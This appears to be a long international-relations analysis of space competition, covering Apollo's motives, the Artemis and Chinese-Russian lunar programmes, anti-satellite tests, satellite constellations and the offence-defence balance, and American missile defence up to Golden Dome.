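According to Undark (2020), the historian Teasel Muir-Harmony traces Apollo to two setbacks for John F. Kennedy in April 1961: Yuri Gagarin's orbital flight and the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, advised him that major achievements in space raised national prestige even when their scientific, commercial or military value was marginal. Kennedy said he would have chosen a spectacular feat on Earth, such as desalting the ocean, if it had been as convincing.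 A government that feared for its security would not have seen desalination as a substitute. In 1962 Kennedy told the head of NASA, who wanted a broader scientific programme, "I am not that interested in space", and said that only beating the Russians justified the cost.

Barnhart also records evidence that complicates her account. Domestic politics, as well as prestige, encouraged competition, and an aide told Senator Lyndon Johnson that the issue could "blast the Republicans out of the water". Ordinary Americans were calmer than their politicians. In a Gallup poll taken days after Sputnik's launch, 61 per cent thought that satellites would probably be put to good uses. Sputnik, which began the race, was also hardly a calculated bid by the Soviet state. Barnhart leaves Soviet motives aside, but notes that the satellite came almost entirely from the engineer Sergei Korolev and his team, and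 that Khrushchev had expected just another rocket launch.

A realist can answer that prestige is a form of power, because it affects how other states align. Johnson argued that countries "tend to line up with the country they believe to be the leader". On this view, Apollo was a form of external balancing, a way to keep allies and win over neutrals. Polls gave the idea some support. The share of French respondents who favoured neutrality rose from 39 to 57 per cent in the year to October 1958.

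But that was also the year the Fourth Republic collapsed and Charles de Gaulle returned to power, so Sputnik was at most one cause among several. When France did leave NATO's integrated command, in 1966, the American space programme was pulling ahead. The political scientist Jonathan Mercer, whom Barnhart cites, thinks that prestige is an illusion with little effect on international influence. American leaders clearly believed that prestige would influence other governments, but there is much less evidence that it did. The realist reply also risks becoming untestable, because if anything that impresses foreigners counts as power, no spending on spectacle could count against the theory.

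Musgrave and Nexon (2018), in *Defending Hierarchy from the Moon to the Indian Ocean*, take a position between the two. As constructivists, they hold that shared ideas shape what states want, and they interpret Apollo as a defence of America's place at the top of an international hierarchy. They still see this as power politics, but of a kind that military and economic competition can't explain. They also point out that President Nixon ended the programme in 1972. That is easier to understand if the aim was to be first, since a state that needed the Moon for its safety would have stayed.

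Apollo also shows a weakness in the prediction that one state's build-up will follow its rival's. American spending did follow Soviet launches, as predicted, but for reasons that had little to do with survival. The timing of a response doesn't show whether a state acted out of fear or wounded pride. The project it chose is better evidence, because a frightened state should buy whatever repairs its weakness.

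### Two programmes in late 2026

NASA's Artemis programme sent an uncrewed capsule around the Moon in 2022 and four astronauts in 2026. Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026) reports that the third mission, once intended as a landing, will now test docking with commercial landers in mid-2027. The landing has moved to Artemis IV, tentatively scheduled for early 2028. NASA will wait for test results before choosing between landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*. In November NASA announced up to $10 billion in contracts for a base it hopes to build by 2032 (Dinner, 2026, *NASA unveils $10 billion in moon base contracts*).

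China and Russia lead the International Lunar Research Station, a planned base on the Moon's surface and in lunar orbit. China has flown nearly all the missions so far. It brought back samples from the near side of the Moon in 2020 and from the far side in 2024. No other country has returned samples from the far side. Kovac's *China delays ambitious Chang’e 7 mission to find water on the moon* puts China's crewed landing by 2030 and the start of construction in 2031. The same article dates NASA's base to 2036, while Dinner dates it to 2032, so it is unclear which country would finish first. Chang'e-7, a robotic probe meant to search for ice near the south pole, missed its August 2026 launch and will not fly before 2027.

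Russia's main contribution to its joint lunar project with China would be a nuclear power plant. Space Daily's *Russia has committed to a joint lunar power station with China* (2026) puts the target date at 2036 and notes that Russia's only attempt at a Moon landing since 1976 ended in a crash in 2023. Russia's next lunar mission, the orbiter Luna-26, should follow in 2028, according to David's *Can Russia make a lunar comeback in 2028?* (2026).

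The American reactor has an earlier deadline. Jspace News' *NASA seeks industry partners for a Moon nuclear reactor* (2026) describes a 20-kilowatt system, ready to launch by 2030, that would power a base through the two-week lunar night. The reactor programme is one of the clearer cases of a state responding to a rival's plans. When NASA's acting administrator, Sean Duffy, ordered the programme sped up in the summer of 2025, he cited the Chinese and Russian plans and warned that the first country to install a reactor might declare a keep-out zone. He asked for 100 kilowatts, five times what NASA now seeks.

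American lunar policy as a whole has followed China's less closely. George W. Bush announced a return to the Moon in 2004, Barack Obama cancelled it in 2010, and Donald Trump revived it in 2017. China's robotic programme advanced throughout, so these reversals fit poorly with the realist prediction that policy stays steady under new leaders. Since 2017, however, the United States has kept the goal through two changes of president while Chinese capabilities have grown, as realists would expect.

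### The south pole and safety zones

Both programmes are heading for the lunar south pole because scientists think craters there contain frozen water. CNN's *This year could mark a space-race tipping point* (2026) explains that a base could turn the ice into drinking water, breathable air or rocket fuel. Good sites are scarce because a solar-powered base needs a sunlit spot close to permanently dark craters. Even near Shackleton crater, where Chang'e-7 is supposed to land, the best lighting may last only about 100 days a year, according to Chinese state television, quoted in David's *What Delayed China's Moon Mission?* (2026). This scarcity makes securing a good site a stronger motive than it was in the 1960s. *This Time, Not for Prestige*, a 2017 commentary from CNAS, a Washington think tank, argued that the United States now risked losing resources and strategic opportunities as well as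 prestige.

The Outer Space Treaty forbids states from claiming territory on the Moon. The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States and seven partners signed in 2020, allow for "safety zones", areas in which one operator's work might harm another's. Signatories promise to announce such zones, coordinate with others and respect free access. Critics worry that a zone around the best ridge would in practice amount to owning it. Dmitry Rogozin, then head of Russia's space agency, Roscosmos, compared the American approach to the invasion of Iraq.

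The argument is still about rules, since nobody has a lunar base to protect, but it could become a security dilemma. A wide zone around a reactor might be a sensible precaution or an attempt to keep rivals out, and other countries couldn't tell which. Reactors could also ease the competition, because a base that has one would depend less on solar power from the few sunlit ridges.

### Who joined, and why

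Uzbekistan became the 77th country to sign the Accords on 19 October 2026 (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). The research station has far fewer members. Roscosmos counts 16 countries, including Russia and China, and two international organisations (RIA Novosti, 2026, *Еще одна страна присоединилась к проекту российско-китайской лунной станции*). A Chinese count from November puts the total at 17 countries and organisations.

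Most governments that have chosen a side have chosen the American one, which is the opposite of what we would expect if states balanced against the strongest power. Political scientists call siding with the stronger power bandwagoning, but that term suggests more commitment than the Accords require, because signatories owe no money and need not contribute to a mission.

Stephen Walt's version, in which states balance against threats, better explains the choices of a few members. India has signed the Accords and Pakistan has joined the Chinese-led station, which matches their rivalry with each other and India's with China. Belarus and Nicaragua, both under American sanctions, are in the Chinese-led group. The states that supply major parts of Artemis are mostly American allies. The European Space Agency builds the service module for the crew capsule, and a Canadian flew on the 2026 mission.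 But many of these partners had worked with NASA for decades on the International Space Station, so habit and shared hardware may explain their participation as much as fear of China does.

Perceived threat explains very little about why the most recent signatories joined. San Marino, Croatia and Albania signed in September 2026, and none has an obvious reason to fear China on the Moon. Djibouti, which NASA (2026) welcomed the same month, hosts both an American and a Chinese military base. Dooren (2026) reports in *NASA Welcomes Côte d’Ivoire as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory* that NASA's deputy administrator said the two countries already cooperated on Earth and were now extending their partnership, which is diplomatic language but probably close to the truth.

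China offers its partners more tangible rewards. Guangming Online's *How is China exploring space together with the world?* (2026), a reprint from the state news agency Xinhua, lists six foreign instruments on Chang'e-7 and payloads involving 11 countries and regions on Chang'e-8. On 25 November 2026 Muhammad Zeeshan Ali of Pakistan became the first foreign astronaut to board the Chinese space station. A country without its own rockets gets much more from a place on a Chinese lander than from a statement of principles. Some countries, including Thailand and Senegal, have joined the lunar station project and also signed the Accords, which would be hard to do if they saw the two groups as opposing alliances.

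Concern about relative gains is clearest in American law. Since 2011, Congress has barred NASA from working directly with China without special clearance. Scientists have still found ways to work together, and in 2025 China granted researchers at American, British, French, German and Japanese institutions access to its lunar samples. *International Cooperation during the Space Race* (Cross, 2022) finds that the main countries in the first space race were also determined to find ways to cooperate.

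### Russia's choice of partner

Among the members, Russia's choice matters most for realism. Russia once worked with both camps, as a long-standing partner in the International Space Station. Mearsheimer's theory predicts that Russia would side with the United States against China, which borders Russia and might come to dominate East Asia. According to India's World, he attributes Russia's anomalous alignment with China to American efforts to bring Ukraine into NATO. That explanation relies on a policy he considers a mistake, and his theory does little to explain why governments make mistakes.

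This may not be an anomaly for Waltz. If the United States is still the strongest of the three, the two weaker powers are combining against it as he predicted. Mearsheimer's account differs because he considers geography, and treats a powerful neighbour as more dangerous than a more powerful state across an ocean.

The lunar record suggests that Russia's dependence on China also played a part, although it came later. In 2020 Rogozin dismissed NASA's planned lunar space station as too American, and in March 2021 Russia and China agreed to build the research station together. Russia's isolation after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 therefore cannot have caused the choice, but it did remove the alternatives, since the European Space Agency withdrew from Russia's lunar missions that year. Moscow now offers reactor technology, one of the few things it might still do better than Beijing.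 Russian engineers have some experience with it because the Soviet radar satellites that tracked American ships in the Cold War ran on small reactors.

The lunar partnership between China and Russia is a weak form of balancing, and is better evidence that the two are politically aligned than that they have pooled their power. China can reach the Moon without Russian help, and a reactor promised for 2036 adds nothing to either country's strength today. Russia also still operates the International Space Station with the United States.

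### What the Moon could add to military power

The Moon would be a poor place from which to attack the Earth, although American politicians often describe it as ground that China must not control. It is about 384,000 kilometres away, and the Apollo astronauts took roughly three days to get there, whereas a long-range missile reaches another continent in about half an hour. The Outer Space Treaty also bans military bases and weapons tests on the Moon. Lunar ice could supply fuel for further missions, but no one has mined any, and China has not yet launched the probe it built to look for ice.

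More plausible military uses lie in the space between the Earth and the Moon. Sensors there could watch satellites in high orbits from the far side, and relay stations could keep distant spacecraft in contact. China plans to launch 30 small satellites into this region before 2030, with institutions from Egypt, Indonesia and other countries, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). The satellites' stated purpose is to monitor space weather and gamma-ray bursts, and at 30 kilograms or less they seem well suited to it. But experience running such a network would also help a state track other countries' spacecraft, and the Chinese programme's secrecy makes it harder to confirm that its aims are benign.

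The technology and skills needed for lunar missions may matter more than anything on the Moon. Heavy rockets can launch military satellites as well as landers. To dock with a lander, a crew capsule has to find it, match its orbit and approach gently. A spacecraft sent to inspect or disable a rival's satellite would need to do much the same.

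## China's 2007 anti-satellite test and the military balance in orbit

On 11 January 2007 China fired a modified medium-range ballistic missile at FengYun-1C, one of its own ageing weather satellites, 865 kilometres above the Earth. The missile carried an interceptor that found the satellite with an infrared sensor and steered into it. It was a direct-ascent weapon, which flies straight up and hits its target within minutes, whereas the Soviet interceptors chased their targets in orbit. The Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) counts 3,536 fragments larger than 10 centimetres from the test, about four times as many as all the Soviet tests produced. The air at that altitude is so thin that the fragments could stay in orbit for decades.

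### Tests, a new service and a pledge

Congress had stopped the F-15 anti-satellite tests two decades before China's 2007 test, and the United States had not deployed a replacement, so China was not copying a current American weapon. But American forces had since come to rely on satellites to navigate, communicate and guide their weapons. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*, current as of July 2026, attributes China's anti-satellite weapons to a wish to deter or counter American intervention in a regional war. This is a rival's interpretation, but it is plausible because in 2007 China could not match the American navy or air force and had few satellites of its own to lose. If it is right, the test was a response to American military power on Earth.

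The 2007 test also continued earlier work. The programme grew out of missile-defence and air-defence projects that began between the 1960s and the 1990s, and China had already fired the same type of missile in 2005, without a target, and in 2006, when it passed close to a satellite. The Secure World Foundation counts more than a dozen Chinese tests since 2005, of which only the 2007 one left long-lived debris. In several later tests, China aimed at ballistic missiles instead of satellites, and Beijing described those tests as missile defence.

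In February 2008, a US Navy ship fired an SM-3 missile-defence interceptor at USA 193, a failed American reconnaissance satellite that was about to fall to Earth, and destroyed it. Washington said it wanted to keep the satellite's toxic fuel from reaching the ground, but many observers suspected a reply to the Chinese test thirteen months earlier. The operation itself suggests more caution than such a reply would. *India Says Its Anti-Satellite Weapon Test Created Minimal Space Debris* notes that the US government announced it in advance and struck at about 250 kilometres, low enough for the debris to burn up fairly soon. Whatever the motive, the strike showed China that an interceptor already at sea could hit a satellite.

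India's test fits the realist sequence better, although it came twelve years after China's. The Secure World Foundation's *Indian Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) reports that a former head of the Indian space agency said in 2009 that India had to protect its expensive satellites from adversaries. On 27 March 2019, after a failed attempt in February, an Indian missile destroyed the satellite Microsat-R at about 300 kilometres. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) argued that such a test matters even when others already suspect the capability, because it turns a latent weapon into a proven one. India's most likely adversary in space was its neighbour China, not the more powerful United States. This supports Stephen Walt's view that states balance against threats rather than power alone. Prestige may have influenced the timing, since Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced the success on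 television two weeks before a general election began.

In December 2019 the United States created the Space Force, a separate branch of its armed forces. China had reorganised its military space units in 2015, and by 2017 senior American officials were calling space a "war-fighting domain", a phrase that Townsend says had been taboo. But the idea of a separate service dates back at least to 2001, when a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld warned of a "space Pearl Harbor" and suggested that the country might one day need a military department for space. Members of Congress revived the idea in 2017 over the Pentagon's objections, and President Trump then adopted it. Chinese and Russian progress helped the advocates, but it doesn't explain why the United States created a new service instead of giving the Air Force more money. President Biden kept the Space Force, as realists would expect if the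 threat mattered more than who was president.

Russia destroyed a defunct Soviet satellite with its Nudol missile in November 2021. The test produced about 1,500 trackable fragments and endangered the crew of the International Space Station, including Russian cosmonauts. The U.S. Space Force says that Russia builds such weapons to exploit the American military's dependence on satellites. Russia's own space programme has shrunk from an average of at least 26 launches a year between 1995 and 2015 to 17 in 2025. A declining power can improve its relative position without spending much by threatening something its rival depends on. This explains why Russia wanted the weapon, but not why it needed to hit a satellite, since it had already flown Nudol several times without doing so.

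Five months later, in April 2022, the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent weapons. It then led a United Nations resolution calling on other states to do the same. Nine states voted against, including China and Russia, and nine abstained, including India. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* points out that a satellite is easier to hit than a missile because it follows a predictable path. A state can therefore prove its weapon against missiles or in simulations. Washington gave up very little, kept its interceptors, and had more satellites to protect from debris than anyone else. The Chinese and Russian votes are what realists would expect from states that worry about relative gains. Opponents also reasonably objected that a test ban did not restrict the development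 or use of these weapons, or cover weapons based in space.

The pledge is better evidence than the Cold War tests for James Clay Moltz's argument about learning from shared harms, because debris was the main stated concern. The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) counts 6,904 catalogued fragments from American, Russian, Chinese and Indian tests, of which 2,773 are still in orbit. It also finds that armed forces have used only non-destructive methods, such as jamming, in war.

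### One satellite, a constellation and a whole country

Many American officials believe that attackers have a large advantage in orbit. Townsend quotes two former Pentagon space officials who wrote that threatening satellites is "far easier and cheaper" than defending them. He thinks this is true of individual satellites but misleading as a guide to policy. He measures the offence-defence balance by comparing the cost of an attack with the cost of withstanding it without a serious loss of capability, and he applies this measure at three levels.

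A single satellite is almost impossible to defend. It follows a known path, and any protection uses up mass that could go to instruments. Because military satellites can take almost a decade to design and then serve for 10 to 15 years, the attacker's technology is usually newer. A satellite that leaves its orbit to escape may also stop doing its job, so the attacker can succeed without hitting it. Townsend concludes that offence has a strong advantage here.

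Commanders, however, seldom care which satellite delivers a message or takes a photograph. In a large constellation, a signal can move to another satellite or frequency within moments, so the attacker has to find it again. Townsend therefore rates the contest over a constellation as roughly even, though the balance depends on how many satellites it has and how easily the owner can replace them.

Townsend thinks defence has a slight advantage when an attacker tries to cut off a country's whole access to space, because the attacker would have to disable military, civilian and commercial satellites, some of which also serve neutral countries. He makes an exception for the satellites that warn of missile attacks, because no commercial system can replace them. Fear of nuclear war still deters attacks on them, as it did in the Cold War, but he worries that the United States gives enemies a reason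 to attack them by also using them to support conventional fighting.

The slight advantage that Townsend gives defence depends on a country being able to keep buying services from commercial operators during a war. Russia has warned that commercial satellites used for military purposes may be legitimate targets, and a company such as SpaceX, which owns the Starlink internet constellation, can restrict who uses its network. Still, even an attacker willing to strike neutral satellites would face far more satellites than it did twenty years ago.

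If Townsend is right, officials who believe that offence dominates are making the security dilemma worse. In the arming example from the first section, a government needed to be 67 per cent confident before it held back, or 86 per cent if being caught unarmed would be disastrous. A government that is 75 per cent confident will therefore hold back if it thinks its satellites can survive an attack, and arm if it thinks they can't. If it arms, its rival sees the new weapons but can't know that they result from a mistake about technology. Townsend also cites the political scientist Stephen Van Evera, who argued that states guard military secrets more closely when they think attack is easy. Fewer outsiders can then correct exaggerated estimates of the threat.

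Townsend thinks that orbit comes close to meeting Evan Montgomery's two conditions for safe reassurance, which are a rough balance between offence and defence and that others can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. On this view, a state could reveal its motives by spending its money on spare satellites and backup systems. A government that mistakenly believes attackers have the advantage will reject this option as too dangerous.

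Distinguishability, or whether offensive and defensive systems can be told apart, is the weaker part of Townsend's argument. Since the 1950s the United States has treated satellites that only collect or transmit information as peaceful, and other states have tacitly accepted this. Townsend counts such satellites as defensive and anything that harms them as offensive. But missile-defence interceptors and repair craft with robotic arms do not fit clearly into either category. In 2014 what looked like debris from a Russian launch began to manoeuvre, and observers could not agree whether it was a repair vehicle or a weapon. Townsend expects such cases to become more common. He also notes that a weapon in orbit passes over everyone, so a state can hardly deter one rival without alarming the others.

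### What the United States could lose in a war over Taiwan

In *The U.S.-China Military Balance in Space*, Zachary Burdette (2025) tests the common fear that American forces would be helpless without their satellites. He uses two measures to examine a hypothetical Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Dependence is how much less effective American forces would be with reduced access to space, after allowing for other ways to find targets, navigate and communicate. Resilience is how well satellite networks under attack would keep supporting those forces. Burdette rejects measuring dependence by how much satellite bandwidth the military uses, since heavy use may only mean that satellites are convenient.

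The United States has come to depend more on satellites because China's air power has grown. In 2004 the United States had 24 times as many fourth-generation fighters as China, but by 2024 it had only 1.5 times as many. American reconnaissance aircraft can therefore no longer expect to circle safely near Taiwan, and satellites have to do more of the reconnaissance. This has made American satellites more attractive targets.

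The most important American task would be to sink the ships carrying Chinese troops. China has 78 military transports, and Burdette treats the loss of 50 to 75 per cent of them as one plausible measure of a failed invasion. He cites a 2017 RAND estimate that two attack submarines on patrol in the Taiwan Strait could destroy five transports a day. At that rate China would lose half of them in eight days and three-quarters in twelve. Submarines find ships with their own sonar and periscopes, so they need little help from satellites. But the estimate is less certain now because the Chinese navy has improved since 2017.

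Attacks from a safer distance depend more on satellites. Burdette cites a model in which fifty long-range cruise missiles stop about eleven ships at once, but the attackers have to find those ships, relay their position and guide the missiles. The greatest danger is the loss of GPS. One type of American cruise missile has at least an even chance of landing within 13 metres of its aim point when it has GPS. If it loses the signal, it relies on instruments that track its motion, and small errors accumulate in flight. It might still hit a large hangar but miss a ship, unless its own sensors found the target at the end. American forces would then have to fire more missiles at each target, and recent war games suggest that their stocks would run out quickly anyway.

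Fighter pilots would depend on space much less, because they find enemy aircraft mainly with radar. Hunting mobile missile launchers on the Chinese mainland would depend on space the most, but Burdette thinks the United States could do without such attacks. Even with command of the air over Iraq in 1991, it had no confirmed kills of mobile Scud launchers.

To judge resilience, Burdette asks which satellites each Chinese weapon can reach, how many it can attack, and how quickly.

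| Weapon | What it can attack | What limits a large campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-ascent missile | Satellites in low orbit, with 5 to 15 minutes' flight time | Size of stockpile unknown; one missile per target; debris |
| Satellite that attacks other satellites | Satellites in high orbits as well | Fewer than a dozen have shown suitable manoeuvres; reaching a target can take days |
| Jammer | Radio links between satellites and their users | Must be within line of sight; about eleven Starlink satellites are in view of Taiwan at any time |
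| Laser | Sensors on imaging satellites | Five suspected sites; one target at a time, usually again on every pass |
| Cyberattack | Possibly a whole network at once | Finding a flaw takes time; each operator needs a separate attack |

The time China would need to destroy a satellite constellation varies widely. At ten interceptions a day, it would need almost two years to destroy the 6,866 communications satellites that SpaceX had in 2024. That pace is fast, since the American military's goal during the Cold War was six to ten interceptions a week. At the same rate of ten a day, China could destroy the 160 American military intelligence satellites of 2024 in 16 days if its missiles could reach them all. Adding the 208 commercial ones would extend this to 37 days. GPS had only 32 military satellites, but they orbit well above the height that China's missiles have been proven to reach. Losing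 a few would cause temporary gaps in coverage rather than an immediate collapse.

Burdette concludes that China could probably degrade American access to space but not eliminate it. American forces need some access much more than they need undisturbed access. If half the imaging satellites were lost, the rest would still pass overhead regularly. The United States could also launch replacements, and between 2021 and 2023 its fastest time from order to launch fell from 21 days to 27 hours.

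Secrecy limits how firm these conclusions can be. Burdette does not know how many anti-satellite missiles China has or how accurate American weapons are without GPS. He assumes that the United States will keep investing in new satellites and in backups on Earth, and that it will be able to use commercial networks in wartime. China could also develop cheaper interceptors, perhaps launched in large numbers from high-altitude aircraft. These uncertainties affect his estimate of how long American satellites would last more than his central point, that an attacker has to defeat a network in the time available during a war.

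### Six large satellites or 600 small ones

A comparison using Burdette's figures shows how much the number of satellites matters. Suppose one country tracks enemy ships with six large satellites worth $1 billion each, and another uses 600 small ones worth $2 million each, roughly Burdette's estimate for building and launching a light Starlink satellite. An attacker wants to destroy half of each constellation. It can fire ten missiles a day, all of which hit, and each costs $8 million, the middle of Burdette's range of $5 million to $11 million.

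| | Six large satellites | 600 small satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles needed | 3 | 300 |
| Cost of the missiles | $24 million | $2.4 billion |
| Time needed | Less than a day | 30 days |
| Cost of replacing the losses | $3 billion | $600 million |
| Replacement cost per dollar of attack | $125 | 25 cents |

In the first case, the defender cannot afford to replace satellites as fast as the attacker can destroy them. In the second, the attacker spends four times as much as the defender. Jervis asks how much a state must spend to offset each dollar a rival spends on attack, and the answer is completely different in the two cases even though the missile is the same. The defender also benefits from how long the attack takes. In twelve days, the attacker would destroy only 120 of the 600 small satellites, while RAND's two submarines could sink three-quarters of the Chinese transports in that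 time.

The defender's cost advantage is less secure than its advantage in time. A heavier Starlink satellite costs about $5.55 million by Burdette's estimate, so if the missile costs only $5 million, the defender spends $1.11 for each dollar the attacker spends. Burdette therefore claims only that the attacker's cost advantage is shrinking and may have reversed for some satellites. Small satellites also produce poorer images, though a resolution of five metres is reportedly enough to identify a warship. The debris from 300 collisions could damage the attacker's own satellites.

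### Starlink, Guowang and Qianfan

A proliferated constellation is a network of hundreds or thousands of small satellites that keeps working when some are lost. SpaceX's Starlink is by far the largest, and it has grown since Burdette counted 6,866 satellites in 2024. Ukraine's army came to rely on Starlink after Russia's invasion in 2022, and this reliance showed other governments the network's military value. The American armed forces are building their own constellations, with at least 489 satellites announced when Burdette was writing.

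China's two main rivals to Starlink are Guowang, a national network, and Qianfan, also known as G60, which is run from Shanghai. The U.S. Space Force counted 168 Guowang and 200 Qianfan satellites launched by 1 June 2026. Du and Deng (2026), in *Zhuque-2E rocket launches 10 satellites into space*, reported ten more Qianfan satellites on 15 September, which takes that network past 210. Guowang has been launching about once every two weeks, from its 23rd group on 4 August (Chen, 2026, *我国成功发射卫星互联网低轨23组卫星*) to its 29th on 9 November (Chen, 2026, *我国成功发射卫星互联网低轨29组卫星*).

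These numbers are small compared with Starlink's, in large part because SpaceX reuses its boosters, while China is still developing that ability. China hoped to make 140 launches of all kinds in 2026 but had made only 37 by the end of June. Xin (2026), in *Starlink rival Qianfan hits satellite milestone*, reported that the company behind Qianfan was under pressure to launch faster.

The Chinese constellations look like the response in kind that realists predict, because they imitate an American system that came first. But Beijing also has commercial reasons to want a share of the satellite internet market. Starlink fits the prediction poorly, because SpaceX built it to sell internet access and no Chinese programme prompted it. Starlink acquired its strategic importance later, so the build-up is an unusual arms race, if it is one at all.

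The motive may not matter much for the balance in orbit. A constellation built for profit still gives an attacker thousands of extra targets. It also makes its owner more vulnerable to debris, so if China has large networks in low orbit, it has more reason than in 2007 to avoid destroying satellites there. Burdette finds that Chinese military writers increasingly prefer limited attacks, such as jamming, and China's growing stake in space is one likely cause. Defensive realists can cite this as a case where new technology makes restraint more attractive without any change in intentions.

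### The same protection for Chinese missiles

Refraining from attacks on satellites could still make the fighting on Earth more dangerous, because satellites can help missiles hit ships. China had 36 satellites in 2010 and more than 1,000 in 2024, according to Burdette. The U.S. Space Force now counts 1,506, including more than 510 that can collect intelligence with cameras, radar or radio receivers. Some of these detect a ship's radar and radio signals and can locate it to within tens of kilometres. An imaging satellite then images that smaller area and produces coordinates precise enough for a missile. Communications networks such as Guowang could help relay the coordinates quickly.

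Stephen Biddle and Ivan Oelrich predicted that China would struggle to hit moving targets more than 400 to 600 kilometres from its coast, partly because its enemies could destroy the satellites it needed to see that far. Burdette thinks this prediction no longer holds. At ten interceptions a day, the United States would need 51 days to destroy 510 satellites, and it would face the same problems of cost, debris and retaliation that China does. Erickson (2025), in *Latest “Space Threat Fact Sheet” & Annex from Headquarters Space Force Intelligence*, argues that it is no longer credible to think Beijing lacks what it needs to aim its long-range missiles. The United States can't count on destroying China's satellites, though having them doesn't guarantee China a hit, because an American carrier can move, stay silent or hide among decoys.

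Townsend counts a satellite that only observes as defensive because it harms nothing in space. His categories do not capture the threat to a ship under observation, whose crew would see the satellite as part of a weapon. China may spread its sensors over hundreds of satellites simply so that they survive, and the United States would want the same for its own. Yet each improvement makes the other side's ships and bases less safe, so the security dilemma persists even if defence gains the advantage in orbit.

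This may explain why rivalry has not eased as constellations have grown. Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026) lists 13 states that are developing ways to attack satellites, of which the United States, Russia and China have the largest arsenals. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that the Space Force was racing to deploy weapons to match China's and Russia's. Samson and Brett's *The Counterspace Surge* (2026) reports that American surveillance satellites have closely approached three Chinese ones, and that France, Germany, India and Japan are interested in "bodyguard" satellites, which could protect other satellites or attack them.

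Offensive realists would say they expected hard competition regardless of the offence-defence balance. Defensive realists can answer that officials still overestimate the attacker's advantage, and Townsend provides some evidence that they did in 2020. Burdette also worries that parts of the Chinese military may still think an attack on American satellites could decide a war. But officials do not have to misjudge the balance to want these weapons, since even one who accepted all of Burdette's figures would want some way to interfere with the satellites that guide Chinese missiles.

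The growth of satellite constellations has changed which weapons make sense. Burdette recommends that the United States use jammers, lasers and large numbers of decoys against China's networks, and save missiles for China's most capable satellites. Other countries are looking for ways to disable many satellites at once. *Space Force officer shares intelligence on threats to space systems* (Werner, 2026) describes an American briefing on Chinese research into a ground-based, high-power microwave weapon for attacking satellites. The United States also says that Russia is developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon. A nuclear explosion in low orbit could disable a constellation too large to destroy with ten missiles a day, but it would also damage the attacker's own satellites, as the Starfish Prime test showed in 1962.

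## American missile defence and weapons in orbit, 2025 to 2026

Nuclear powers have treated each other's missile defences as threats since the 1960s, even though interceptors are used only after a missile has been launched. Each power deters attack by being able to retaliate, and a defence far too small to stop a full attack might still stop a retaliation that a first strike had already weakened. A state with such a defence therefore has more reason to strike first, and its rival, knowing this, has more reason to arm.

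### How a small shield can help an attacker

To illustrate the effect with invented figures, suppose country B has 400 nuclear warheads and country A could destroy 90 per cent of them in a surprise attack. A then builds a shield that can stop 30 warheads.

| Warheads that reach A | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| B attacks with all 400 | 400 | 370 |
| B retaliates with the 40 that survive A's first strike | 40 | 10 |

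The shield makes little difference against B's whole force, because it stops less than 8 per cent of the warheads, but it stops 75 per cent of those B has left after a first strike by A. A's leaders may want protection only from an accident or a small nuclear power, but B still has to plan for the case in which only ten of its warheads get through.

B could land 40 warheads again by building 300 more, for a total of 700, since 70 would then survive and the shield would stop 30 of them. A might well take this buildup for a sign of greed. Moving about 34 of B's existing warheads onto submarines or trucks that A cannot find would be cheaper. B could also plan to launch everything as soon as its radars indicate an attack, which would cost very little but could start a nuclear war over a false alarm.

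The example makes a first strike look more attractive than it would be. Ten nuclear explosions would be a catastrophe for A, and few leaders would accept that even if the first strike succeeded. Russia also keeps many warheads on submarines and mobile launchers, so a first strike would leave it with far more than a tenth of its arsenal. China's smaller arsenal is closer to the example. But planners in both countries have to consider how large a shield might become, and an interceptor that can hit a missile in space can also hit a satellite. Orbital interceptors therefore belong in the top row of Jervis's table, where other states cannot tell an offensive posture from a defensive one.

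### Reagan's shield and the Soviet response

In March 1983 President Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to shoot down Soviet missiles, partly from orbit. Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, trace the idea to 1961, when the US Air Force set up a project for orbital interceptors to compete with the Army's ground-based ones. Reagan's programme eventually produced a design called Brilliant Pebbles, in which each small satellite carried its own sensor and a "kill vehicle" that would ram a rising missile. The satellites could spot missile launches themselves, so they did not need a second set of satellites to direct them. But putting them in orbit required more rocket launches than were affordable at the time, and the Clinton administration closed the initiative in 1993.

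Part of the Soviet build-up came before the American programme, so it was not entirely the response that realists predict. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, the Soviet leadership had ordered work on orbiting lasers and missiles about five years before Reagan's 1983 speech, under a programme named Fon. These weapons were for attacking satellites, not missiles. After the speech, Soviet design bureaus proposed projects to match the American ones, but the state could not afford to compete. The "battle station" platform that fell into the Pacific in 1987 probably drew on work from both before and after the speech.

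Moscow had also prepared for missile defences much earlier. After signing the Outer Space Treaty, it deployed a partial-orbit nuclear weapon that could fly south over Antarctica and reach the United States from a direction American radars did not face. The weapon also flew lower than an ordinary missile, whose high arc gives a defender more warning. The Foreign Policy Research Institute thinks that weapons like this made it easier for the Soviet Union to accept limits on missile defence in 1972, because it had another way to get past American defences if the treaty failed. The Soviet Union retired the weapon in 1983, the same year that Reagan announced his programme, which suggests that American defences alone did not determine what Moscow built.

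The United States withdrew from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. In 2018, Vladimir Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons, including the heavy missile Sarmat, and said that Russia had built them because of the American withdrawal. Although leaders always have reasons to blame a rival for their own weapons, Sarmat's design supports this explanation. The missile can also fly over the South Pole, a route that only makes sense as a way round defences that face north.

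### Golden Dome

President Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan a new missile shield on 27 January 2025, a week after he returned to office. The programme, soon renamed Golden Dome, had to include "proliferated space-based interceptors capable of boost-phase intercept". The boost phase is the few minutes when a missile's engines are still burning. It is a good time to intercept the missile because it has not yet released its warheads or any decoys.

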